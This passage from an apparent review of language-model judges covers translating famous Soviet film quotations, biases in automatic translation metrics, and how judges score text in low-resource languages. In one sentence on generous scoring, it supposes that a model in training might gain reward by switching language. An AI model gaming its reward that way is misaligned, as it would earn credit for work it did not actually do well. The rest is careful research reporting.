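| A list of the quotations | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| The list and the approved analyses | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| The list, analyses and approved translations | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Instructions to find and analyse the quotations itself | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

On *Ivan Vasilievich*, telling the model which lines are famous helped a little, and explaining them removed nearly all the errors. The analyses helped less on *The Diamond Arm*, where they improved the human score only from 0.17 to 0.15.

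### Judging the film or only the quotations

Zamaraeva and colleagues used Sonnet 5.5 as a judge in two ways. The whole-film judge reads all the Russian subtitles and their translation, without a reference translation, and lists errors anywhere in the text. Its prompt is more specific than GEMBA's. It counts the loss of humour, wordplay or cultural references as a major error, and allows creative departures from the literal meaning if they preserve the effect. But it doesn't specify which lines to check.

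The quotation-level judge receives only the quotations, each with its Russian text, the approved reference, the approved analysis and the translation to assess. Its prompt allows different wording, and even a different cultural reference, if it serves the same purpose for the new audience. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 5.5 did the same task for comparison.

Three quality-estimation metrics also scored the translations, once across the whole film and once on the quotations alone. For each film, the researchers compared every scorer's ranking of the six conditions with Zamaraeva's. These are the average rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) over the five films:

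| Scorer | Text scored | GPT-6 Sol's translations | Opus 5.5's translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Whole film | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| CometKiwi | Whole film | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| xCOMET | Whole film | −0.30 | +0.13 |
| MetricX-24 | Whole film | −0.31 | +0.07 |
| CometKiwi | Quotations | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| xCOMET | Quotations | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| MetricX-24 | Quotations | −0.61 | −0.25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Quotations, with analysis and reference | +0.80 | +0.73 |
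| Haiku 5.5 | Quotations, with analysis and reference | +0.72 | +0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | Quotations, with analysis and reference | +0.59 | +0.59 |

The −0.21 doesn't show that the whole-film judge ranks translations backwards. With only six conditions per film, a correlation can vary widely by chance. For Opus's translations, the same judge had a correlation of −0.99 on *Ivan Vasilievich* and +0.60 on *The Diamond Arm*. Its averages are compatible with no relationship to the human ranking. The human ranking also covers only the quotations, so the judge may have assessed the other 97 per cent of each film well.

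The two uses of Sonnet differ in several ways. The quotation-level judge is given the lines to assess, a reference for each and an explanation of what matters in it. Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing evaluation with and without human input. Running Sonnet on the quotations without the references or explanations would help separate these effects, but only the metrics were tested that way.

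### One evaluator and her own answer key

Some of the agreement is built in, because Zamaraeva both approved the analyses and references and gave the English scores. In the condition where a model simply copied the approved translations, she was judging lines she had already accepted, and the judge's prompt says that a translation identical to the reference has no errors. Without that condition, Sonnet's average correlation fell to 0.67 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.52 for Opus, which is still more than chance would readily produce. GPT-5-mini's fell to 0.28, which could well be chance.

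Zamaraeva didn't reward translations just for following her analyses, though. In *The Pokrov Gates*, a woman says sarcastically, "Some cook you are!" With the analysis in its prompt, GPT-5.2 sometimes turned this into a direct insult, such as "You kitchen menace!" Zamaraeva rated the translations from this condition the worst for the film, while Sonnet rated them the best after the approved translations. A judge with an answer key may therefore give too much credit to a translation that follows the key clumsily.

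Agreement was also lower for individual lines than for conditions. Across about 400 quotations translated by GPT-6 Sol, the correlation between Sonnet's scores and Zamaraeva's was 0.44. She found no errors in many of the lines, and Sonnet's scores varied from one run to the next, so averaging over a condition made the scores more reliable. The averages are adequate for comparing conditions, but a score for a single line is much weaker evidence.

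Comparisons between translation models are even less reliable. Sonnet and GPT-5-mini both preferred Opus's unaided translations to GPT-6 Sol's on all five films, while Zamaraeva preferred them on only one. Anthropic makes both Sonnet and Opus, which might explain Sonnet's preference but not that of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model.

### Too many routine lines

A simple calculation shows how a whole-film score can conceal errors in the quotations. On *Ivan Vasilievich*, GPT-6 Sol's score improved from 0.40 to 0.02 with the analyses. Over 11 quotations, that is a difference of roughly four major errors. The whole-film score divides by the number of subtitle entries, of which there are 840, so the improvement changes it by only

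4 / 840 ≈ 0.005

A judge that caught all four errors could still rank the worse translation higher if it listed five extra major errors in the routine lines of the better one.

A judge may also find fewer errors when a text is long. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models list translation errors in passages of about 100, 500 and 2,700 tokens. When the passages were long, the models marked fewer errors than in the same text divided into short ones, and two of the three ranked translation systems less accurately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged around 300 tokens when it assessed whole documents, compared with a total of about 1,000 when it assessed the same documents in separate segments.

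When Domhan and Zhu showed the judge the full text but asked about one sentence at a time, its accuracy depended much less on text length. That might help with films, whose subtitle files are far longer than anything they tested. But it would not solve the problem of averaging, because even a complete list of errors would be mostly about routine dialogue.

Length doesn't always make judging harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on texts averaging over 9,000 tokens. Accuracy fell with length on scientific surveys but not on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer texts. In one example that resembles the problem with the films, a chemistry answer of about 12,000 tokens covers plenty of related material but gives only a few sentences to the user's question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, compared with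 a human score of 5.87.

### Metrics that prefer the source wording

When the quality-estimation metrics scored just the quotations, their correlations with the human ranking became more negative, so dilution was not the only problem. The metrics tended to rank unaided translations among the best and those made with the analyses among the worst. Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute this to the preference for literal wording that Marmonier and colleagues found with idioms.

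They describe the metrics' agreement with the human as compatible with chance. Their one-sided test measures only whether a metric agreed better than chance, and none did. But by the same test, chance alone would very rarely produce correlations as negative as CometKiwi's −0.67 and −0.55. On these lines, CometKiwi systematically gave higher scores to the conditions that the human liked least.

The preference is much weaker for individual lines. Across GPT-6 Sol's translated quotations, CometKiwi's correlation with the human was +0.06, which is close to zero. Differences between quotations probably obscure the preference, since a metric may give some lines low scores however a model translates them.

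### What the whole-film judge complained about

An appendix examines the complaints that GPT-5.4, an older whole-film judge, made about GPT-5.2's translations. GPT-5.4-mini compared the complaints about quotations with the approved analyses. On *Ivan Vasilievich*, 7 per cent of the complaints concerned a quotation, and GPT-5.4-mini judged that 16 per cent of those it checked matched the real difficulty of the line. Across all five films, 14 per cent of the complaints concerned a quotation, and it judged that 11 per cent of those it checked matched the difficulty. It also rated 81 per cent of the cases it checked as unnecessarily harsh.

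The quotations make up only 2 per cent of the subtitle entries in *Ivan Vasilievich* but drew 7 per cent of the judge's complaints, over three times their share. Across all the films, they drew more than five times their share. So although Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the judge focuses mostly elsewhere, it did not ignore these lines. However, it usually objected to something other than the difficulty described in the analysis.

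In one scene, Ivan the Terrible, transported to modern Moscow, dismisses a man's wife with "Leave me, old woman, I am in sorrow". Zamaraeva approved this nearly literal translation because it keeps the tsar's archaic grandeur. GPT-5.4 marked it as a major error, with the comment "This iconic line is rendered too literally to sound funny in English." The judge had apparently recognised the quotation, but it penalised literal wording, whereas the metrics reward it. Some viewers might agree with the judge. The harshness ratings come from a model that had seen Zamaraeva's answers, so they partly measure whether the judge's verdicts match her taste.

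### "Five stars is best"

*Carnival Night* is about a New Year's Eve party at a Soviet house of culture. As Seventeen Moments' *Eldar Riazanov* explains, the organisers try to stop a humourless official and a guest lecturer from spoiling the fun with an educational lecture, which Soviet entertainments had to include. The lecturer turns up drunk, begins counting stars, gets to four, and declares that five stars is best. Soviet viewers knew the best cognac had five stars.

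A word-for-word English translation keeps all the stars but loses the allusion to cognac. An English-speaking viewer may think of hotels or assume that the man is rambling. As with Li Bai's willow, nothing in the translation sounds wrong. Zamaraeva found no way to put the allusion into the dialogue, and her approved version adds a note in brackets about Soviet cognac.

Sonnet seldom penalised translations that lost the allusion, although the prompt gave it this reference and the analysis, so it can't have lacked the necessary knowledge. The prompt also classed a joke that fails to cross a cultural boundary as a major problem. Sonnet either failed to apply this information or judged the line still funny enough without the cognac. The prompt may have encouraged the second view by instructing the judge not to insist on the particular references in an analysis. But Haiku received the same instructions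 and did penalise the loss to some extent, so the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

The correlation barely reflects this blind spot. On *Carnival Night*, Sonnet's ranking of GPT-6 Sol's translations correlated with the human ranking at 0.85. Zamaraeva gave four of the six conditions the same score, 0.15, so to match her ranking Sonnet only had to put the approved translations first and those made with the analyses second. Sonnet's average score for translations made with the analyses was 0.37, just ahead of 0.42 for those made with the character descriptions. The researchers calculated that differences below 0.12 on this film could be noise, which includes this gap of 0.05.

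### Different judges, different blind spots

The judges also differed on two other kinds of loss, both from *The Diamond Arm*. Two quotations get their humour from nonstandard grammar, which the approved translations imitate with "'Twasn't my fault!" and "I ain't doing no such thing!" A third is a rhyming slogan promising that whoever buys a pack of lottery tickets will win a water tower. This is how the three judges treated translations that lost these features or the cognac allusion:

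| What the translation loses | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstandard grammar | Major error | Nearly as severe as the human | Minor error at most |
| Rhyme | Penalised | Seldom penalised | Never penalised |
| Cognac allusion | Seldom penalised | Partly penalised | Never penalised |

Someone choosing a judge for GPT-6 Sol's translations by average correlation would pick Sonnet, although Haiku was better at catching the lost allusion. GPT-5-mini is an even clearer example of how little rank correlation can reveal. It scored the quotations in *The Diamond Arm* as almost free of errors in every condition, yet its correlation with the human ranking on that film was 0.71 because it still put the conditions in roughly the right order.

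A judge's written comments don't always match its scores either. In *The Diamond Arm*, a crook mockingly calls his bandaged accomplice "Kutuzov", after the Russian field marshal who was blind in one eye. Opus 5.5, working from its own analysis, changed the name to "Nelson". Zamaraeva counted this substitution as effective, and Sonnet's comments accepted it as legitimate. But when two translations differed only in the name, Sonnet marked a major error only in the one with "Nelson". Anyone who read only its explanations would have concluded that it was open to cultural adaptation.

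### How much human guidance helps a judge

The film study can't show how much of the quotation-level judge's success comes from the analyses, but other studies suggest that a reference alone contributes little. In Yuan and colleagues' study, references only slightly improved the judge's agreement with human ratings. The largest gain, for fidelity to the literal content, was from 0.41 to 0.46. Han and colleagues' judge also depended much more on its explanations than on its references.

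A larger experiment varied only who wrote the guidance. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), seven models used a short list of yes-or-no criteria to choose the better of two answers to a request. The models were right 47 to 60 per cent of the time with criteria they had written themselves, and 73 to 85 per cent with criteria written by people who had seen the request but not the answers. Each model gained 22 to 28 percentage points.

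Having the models write more criteria didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it used 32 sets of its own criteria instead of 4. The tasks were mostly chat, coding and science questions, not translations. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs that judges tend to get wrong, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. The benefit would presumably be smaller on ordinary text, but famous quotations resemble these pairs in that the worse translation may look good.

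Correct criteria didn't prevent every mistake. In one case, the criteria required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but chose that answer for its better explanation. Sonnet may have done something similar with the cognac, treating the allusion as a minor part of the line's appeal although the analysis presented it as the point of the joke.

In tests on long texts, Chen and colleagues found that guidance helps most when it gives the judge something definite to check. When judges had reference answers, their average accuracy at deciding whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right result rose from 55 to 82 per cent. But criteria for assessing the insight of medical reviews made the judges slightly worse. In an analysis of a film quotation, the claim that English viewers will misunderstand "eggplant caviar" is easy to check against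 a translation, while the claim that a line has mock-heroic charm leaves much more to the judge.

### Finding the lines without a poll

Few works have a poll of their best-loved lines, so Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether software could identify those lines. They tried a model trained to estimate translation difficulty, CometKiwi's scores for unaided translations, and GPT-5-mini's ratings of how hard each subtitle is to translate. All three generally did little better than chance, and worse on some films.

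A judge that searches only when in doubt, like Tian and colleagues' RATE, would probably pass over "five stars" for the same reason.

Models that searched the web for a film's famous lines did much better. The table shows how many of the 71 quotations each model found, and for how many its notes identified the same essential point as the approved analysis:

| Model | Found | Correctly analysed |
|---|---|---|
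| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53 | 40 |
| Opus 5.5 | 58 | 47 |

Sonnet 5.5 decided what counted as a correct analysis, and it may have accepted some explanations that a person would reject. The counts also don't show how many other lines the models listed. A model that listed half the film would find most of the quotations, but its list would be of little use.

The models used these lists to guide their own translations, and the human and automatic scores differ on how much this helped. Zamaraeva rated Opus's translations of every film higher with its own search than without help, whereas Sonnet, the automatic judge, rated them only slightly higher, and on only two films. Part of the difference arises because she credited substitutions such as "Nelson" more readily than Sonnet did.

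Nobody has yet given a judge such a list. Opus's list would point a judge to 58 of the 71 lines that audiences chose, but its notes on 11 of those 58 missed the point. The judge would have to pick out the other 13 from the routine dialogue without help.

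## Judging in many languages: consistency and agreement with native speakers

Russian, Chinese and French all have plenty of text for a model to learn from. To test whether judges do worse in languages with less text, researchers have mostly either presented the same content in different languages to see whether the verdict changes, or compared the judge's scores with those of native speakers.

### The same answer in 25 languages

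The average κ of about 0.3 across 25 languages, quoted earlier, comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025). The study used five datasets with parallel versions in different languages, covering questions about a passage, mathematics problems, translations, summaries and dialogue replies. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, judged each dataset's own correct answers, once with a yes or no and once with a grade from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu treated each language as a rater and calculated Fleiss' κ, so a value of 1 would mean that the verdict on an answer never depended on its language.

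The values in their results table average 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades, somewhat below the stated 0.3. But κ also makes the judges look less consistent than they were. On the questions about a passage, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 97.7 per cent of the answers, yet its κ was only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "yes", chance alone produces very high agreement:

0.977² + 0.023² = 0.955

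A κ of 0.14 then corresponds to an actual agreement of 0.955 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.955) = 0.96, so two versions of an answer in different languages got the same verdict 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o accepted 92.0 per cent of the same answers, and its κ of 0.37 corresponds to an agreement of 91 per cent. Its κ was more than twice as high, even though its verdict changed with the language more often.

Neither figure shows which model is the better judge. Fu and Liu used only correct answers because parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain. A judge that said "yes" to everything without reading it would therefore have been perfectly accurate and consistent, and the experiment can't show which errors a judge would miss.

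Fu and Liu also compared the verdicts in each language with those in English. On the questions about a passage, Spanish and German verdicts agreed with English ones at a Cohen's κ of 0.30 to 0.61. On the mathematics problems, the κ between Llama's Telugu and English verdicts was 0.002. Fu and Liu conclude that verdicts in low-resource languages may be unreliable. That seems right, but some of the inconsistency comes from the task. Aya did especially badly on mathematics despite its multilingual training, and they suspect it is simply weak at the subject.

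Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Qwen 2.5's consistency showed no steady trend between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are better at idioms, since a model can recognise more phrases and still judge ordinary answers inconsistently.

The claim that multilingual training doesn't help is weaker because it rests mainly on Aya. With 32 billion parameters, Aya had an average κ of 0.27 for yes-or-no verdicts, the same as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and behind only GPT-4o. Its developers had also trained it to answer in many languages rather than to judge. *M-Prometheus* (2025) describes judges trained on multilingual judging data. They performed better when that data was originally written in each language, while data translated from English was ineffective.

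Fu and Liu's remedy is a majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but it beat the best of them in only two of ten comparisons. It would help someone who doesn't know which judge to choose, but not with an allusion that all three models miss.

### Ranking well while scoring generously

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that judges tended to give the same text a higher score in languages with less text online. The study used English instructions, each with a better and a worse response, and professional translations of all of these into 22 other languages. Four prompted judges scored the responses from 1 to 5. Four reward models, which are trained to output a number instead of text, also scored them.

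The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously scored languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher average scores to languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (rank correlation −0.81).

Within each language, however, the scorers usually gave the better response the higher score, and their pairwise accuracy was often above 90 per cent. Some invented scores show how both can be true. Suppose that a judge adds half a point to everything in Hindi, and a filter accepts any response that scores above 3:

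| Response | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, better | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Question 1, worse | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Question 2, better | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Question 2, worse | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Question 3, better | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Question 3, worse | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The judge orders all three pairs correctly in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent. But the filter accepts three of the six responses in English and five in Hindi, including two of the worse ones. The filter's decisions in the two languages match for four of the six responses, which gives a Fleiss' κ of 0.25. A constant shift of half a point can therefore produce a κ as low as those in Fu and Liu's experiment, even if the judge is equally capable in both languages.

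With the same threshold for every language, acceptance rates in the real data differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model scored the better response higher in 93 per cent of English pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian pairs, but it accepted 23 per cent of responses in English and 67 per cent in Ukrainian. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse response, which accepts the premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

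Translators could have caused some of this by smoothing out clumsy phrases in the English originals. But translation can't explain the whole pattern, because the Italian and French versions are also translations and scored near the bottom. The writing system isn't a full explanation either, since GPT-4.1-mini, one of two additional judges, was strict in Korean and Japanese on the safety questions.

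Hindi, Hebrew, Arabic and Farsi, the "lower-resource" languages with the most generous scores, all have far more digital text than Darija or Javanese, so the trend may not continue in much smaller languages. Zhou and colleagues also call GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B frontier judges, but both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges score more generously in languages they are weaker in because they have lower expectations there. They measured how improbable each response was under each reward model's underlying language model by summing −log P over the response's tokens. Because the content is the same in every language, a higher total means that the language is harder for the model. Languages with higher totals got higher scores (ρ = 0.81). But language still helped to predict the score after controlling for this total, and within a single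 language, less predictable chat responses mostly got lower scores. Uncertainty therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation.

Subtracting each language's average shift reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61 per cent on average. The rest of the gap remains because the shift varies between responses. The correction also depends on identifying the language. When the researchers put an English frame around Hindi text, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44 per cent of the mixtures as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent.

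*MM-Eval* (2024), an older study, reports a different pattern. In lower-resource languages, judges scored poor responses too high and good ones too low. This narrowing of the gap is worse than a uniform shift because it also makes the better response harder to pick out. One judge gave full marks to a poor response in Amharic and praised it with the words "the passage supports the clear question".

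*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that native speakers mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did to language lessons in ten African languages. This need not contradict the generous scoring reported by Zhou and colleagues, who compared a judge's scores in one language with its scores in another, not with people's scores. GPT-5.2 could score Yoruba more strictly than Yoruba speakers do and still more generously than it scores English.

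A uniform shift in a language's scores does no harm when a judge only chooses between two Greek translations, but it matters when users compare scores across languages or apply one threshold to every language. It may also matter in training, where a model might get more reward by switching language.

### Two languages side by side

When judges compare texts in different languages, the bias can reverse. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most judges preferred an English answer to one in another language, whichever was correct. When both answers were in the same language, judges did better in European languages than in Asian and African ones. Judges might apply a separate standard to each language when they score texts one at a time, but a single standard when they see two together. That would reconcile this preference with generous scoring, though neither study tested it.

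The preference for English isn't universal. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7 and 14.4 per cent of the verdicts differed from those on the English version, and all four judges were most accurate in English. But when Yin showed them an answer and its translation, they usually called it a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese more often. A judge can therefore be less accurate in a language without being biased against it. Chinese is among the best-resourced languages, though, so we can infer little from these results about a less-resourced language such as Amharic.

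### Different texts in each language

Some experiments control content less tightly than they seem to. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, had the same distribution in each language, but the models wrote each dialogue from scratch. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language.

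Chung and Freienthal report that the judge ranked the six models similarly in all three languages on grammar, readability and fluency, but not on coherence, where Kendall's τ was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judgments of coherence don't transfer between languages.

Their own table of average scores doesn't support this. These are the averages for coherence, where the best scores are close to 3:

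| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The order is almost the same in every column. Only the top two and the bottom two change places, and τ calculated from these averages is at least 0.8 for each pair of languages. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its claim about coherence is best set aside until someone does.

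Even real instability would have been hard to interpret, because the dialogues might differ in quality between languages. All six models got their lowest grammar scores in Estonian, the smallest of the three languages. This could mean that GPT-5-mini grades Estonian more strictly, or that the models write worse Estonian. Three native speakers read 100 of the Estonian dialogues and found most of them coherent but unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English.

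*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges without human ratings by damaging good answers. A program removes sentences, shuffles them, changes numbers, deletes names or repeats material, and the judge has to prefer the original. A small, compressed version of Qwen 2.5 did so in 81.5 per cent of its decided comparisons in English, 83.5 per cent in Hindi, 77.0 per cent in Arabic and 66.0 per cent in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two answers, the verdict stayed the same for only 48 per cent of the pairs in Swahili, compared with 63 per cent in English. The judge had no strong preference for either position in Swahili, so the inconsistency was probably noise.

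KC combines accuracy and stability in a reliability score, which is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The gap is 16 points, or 23 per cent of the Hindi score, but the paper calls it a 23-point gap. The gap in plain accuracy is slightly larger, at 17.5 points, so the paper's claim that accuracy understates the problem doesn't hold here.

This is a very small version of the test for poor reading proposed earlier, with one weak model and ten original answers per language. The answers aren't translations of each other, and the program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. Even so, the Swahili result is a concern, because a judge that often prefers a Swahili text with missing or shuffled sentences is unlikely to notice when a proverb has lost its meaning.

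### What speakers of Indian languages thought

Native speakers can tell whether a verdict is right, which consistency alone cannot show. The largest such comparison, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), is now old. It used 90,000 human evaluations of answers by 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three evaluators from Karya, a data company that recruits largely from rural and marginalised communities, assessed each item, and GPT-4 did the same tasks.

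Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language. Ten were about health and finance, and ten were cultural. One Telugu question, for instance, asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. The evaluators and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers and also scored answers singly for language, quality and invented facts. These are the values of κ:

| Task | Questions | Between people | People and GPT-4 |
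|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer | Health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| | Cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 agreed less with people on the cultural questions in both tasks, and Watts and colleagues infer that it lacked cultural context. When the task was to choose between answers, much of the drop may have another cause, since agreement between people also fell by 0.07, compared with a fall of 0.11 in GPT-4's agreement with them. The scores for single answers are better evidence of missing cultural context, because agreement between people fell by only 0.02 while GPT-4's agreement with them fell by 0.13.

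Even this drop might not come entirely from a lack of cultural knowledge. The human evaluators searched online to check for invented facts, but the setup gave GPT-4 no comparable search tool. When both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people. It was also worse than people at spotting grammatical mistakes.

A language's number of speakers didn't predict how well GPT-4 agreed with humans. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, but GPT-4's ranking of the models, based on its single-answer scores, matched the human ranking worst in that language (τ = 0.43). In Telugu, which has fewer speakers, τ was 0.91.

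### Basque and Bashkir

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri tested judges in English, Spanish and Basque. They translated two English collections of scored answers, RECON and FLASK, and kept the English scores, so no native speakers rated the Spanish or Basque answers. GPT-4o had written each RECON answer to deserve a particular score, and three people had rated each FLASK answer.

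GPT-5.2's correlation with the RECON scores was 0.84 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.70 in Basque. With the FLASK scores, it was 0.68, 0.58 and 0.61, slightly higher in Basque than in Spanish. Professional translators had corrected the RECON translations, but the FLASK ones were uncorrected machine translations. If machine translation turns a clear English answer into muddled Basque, the original score no longer fits, and a judge that correctly marks the answer down will agree less with that score.

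The study is more informative about training. Small models trained to judge in Basque, Spanish and English did better on Basque than models trained only on Basque (0.77 against 0.72) and slightly better on Spanish, but worse on English. This result and *M-Prometheus* weaken the conclusion that multilingual training doesn't help. The two studies' findings conflict on translated training data, which Zubiaga and colleagues used throughout. Their models improved on RECON, which was built the same way as the training data, but on FLASK, training on translated data made their 70-billion-parameter model worse in every language.

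They also compared two ways of training a small Basque judge. A model already proficient in Basque, trained to judge on English examples, scored 0.76. A general model trained to judge on Basque examples scored 0.72. Proficiency in Basque seems to have mattered more than training on Basque judging examples, although both methods worked fairly well.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares language-model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for the correctness of the language, though the last could be chance. The judges placed a GPT-2 model above YandexGPT-5-Lite, a much newer Russian model, while the native speakers placed it below.

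The judges also used less of the scale than the native speakers did. Their average scores for the models ranged from 1.89 to 2.89, while the native speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. This resembles the narrowing in *MM-Eval* more than a uniform upward shift. A judge that can't tell good Bashkir from bad would naturally give most texts a middling score.

### Translations into Khmer and Javanese

Newer judges can do much better. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Gemini 3 Flash scored translations from English into five languages without a reference. One native speaker of each language scored 160 of the translations for meaning and for adaptedness, which is how well the wording suits a stated audience and purpose. These are the Pearson correlations between Gemini and the native speakers:

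| Target language | Meaning | Adaptedness |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The figures for meaning are high even for languages with few resources, such as Javanese and Khmer, and far above those for the metric xCOMET, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. Agreement falls as resources shrink, but it stays far above the level in the Bashkir study. The two studies used different judges, tasks and texts, so the gap between them doesn't show that Bashkir is that much harder. Judging a translation may well be easier than judging a free-standing text, because the judge can check the translation's meaning against the English source.

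The paper also compares these correlations with the correlation of 0.48 between two human raters quoted earlier, but that figure comes from different translations. As in the Darija study, some very bad outputs may also have made agreement easier here. The smallest translation model often produced the wrong language, such as Indonesian instead of Javanese, or answered a question instead of translating it. Each language had one rater, so we also can't tell how much two Javanese speakers would have differed.

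Adaptedness is more relevant to allusions, since it covers things a translation can get wrong while keeping the meaning. One Khmer translation got full marks for meaning but 50 for adaptedness, with the comment that it was perfect but "the tone is too harsh". Adaptedness also covers conventions such as the customary storyteller's opening that a Javanese fairy tale needs. Gemini agreed less with the native speakers on adaptedness in every language, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better.

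Ukrainian has the largest drop, from 0.80 to 0.57, although it has much more text online than Javanese. Gemini can evidently judge meaning in Ukrainian. Its judgements of what sounds right between friends may differ from a typical Ukrainian speaker's, or this particular speaker may have had unusual preferences.

*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026) also reports high agreement on answers in three minority languages of China. Judges' scores for 450 samples correlated with human experts' scores at 0.76 to 0.78. Judges can evidently be useful in low-resource languages, at least when the judge is strong and the task fairly ordinary.

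### How rarely anyone checks

Most people who use a judge in a small language don't run such a comparison. *Challenges and Recommendations* searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of 650 papers that mentioned judging by language models, only 33 used a judge and focused on multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, two checked only its consistency, and eight didn't check the judge at all.

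A check in at least one language often leaves out the languages that matter. One paper built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where ratings already existed. Three of the eight papers without any check used their judges on low-resource languages. One of these had three models score answers in Yoruba and had no Yoruba speaker check any of the scores.

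At least half the languages were low-resource in only eight of the 33 papers, and six of those focused on South Asia. No paper covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or a Pacific Island language. The search used a snapshot from November 2025, so it missed the 2026 studies, several of which did ask native speakers.

### Consistent and wrong

When no ratings from native speakers are available, consistency across languages is only a partial substitute. A judge that accepts an answer in Spanish and rejects the same answer in Telugu must be wrong in one of the two languages, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Consistency can even fall as a judge improves.

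Imagine two judges that accept or reject three translations, each in an English, a Greek and a Swahili version:

| Translation | Right verdict | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Accept | Accepts all three versions | Accepts all three versions |
| Wrong number | Reject | Rejects all three versions | Rejects all three versions |
| Lost allusion | Reject | Accepts all three versions | Rejects the English, accepts the other two |

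Judge A never detects the lost allusion, so it is right in six of nine cases, but its κ is 1. Judge B detects the loss in English and is right in seven cases, but its κ is only 0.55. Choosing a judge by consistency would therefore favour Judge A, even though it is right less often.

Allusions pose a further problem because the right verdict can depend on the language. A literal English version of the drunken lecturer's "five stars is best" loses the allusion to cognac, but a literal Ukrainian version probably keeps it, since many Ukrainian viewers grew up with the same cognac. A judge that gave both versions the same score would look fair in an experiment like Fu and Liu's but would be wrong about one of them.

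### Language and culture

As with the willow in Li Bai's poem, a judge can recognise an expression from English books and still read the original language poorly, or read the language well and miss the expression. A judge that reads Darija poorly needs more Darija text of any kind, but a short glossary could be enough for one that only misses the idioms.

Most of the experiments above can't distinguish between these faults. KC damaged answers mechanically, which tests whether a judge can follow the language but not whether it knows the culture. Zhou and colleagues translated questions and answers from English, so their material contains little that only a Hindi or Hebrew speaker would know. When native speakers score whole texts, as in the Bashkir study, both kinds of mistake count towards the same figure. Even the weak results for literal idioms in Greek and Arabic could come from either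 fault.

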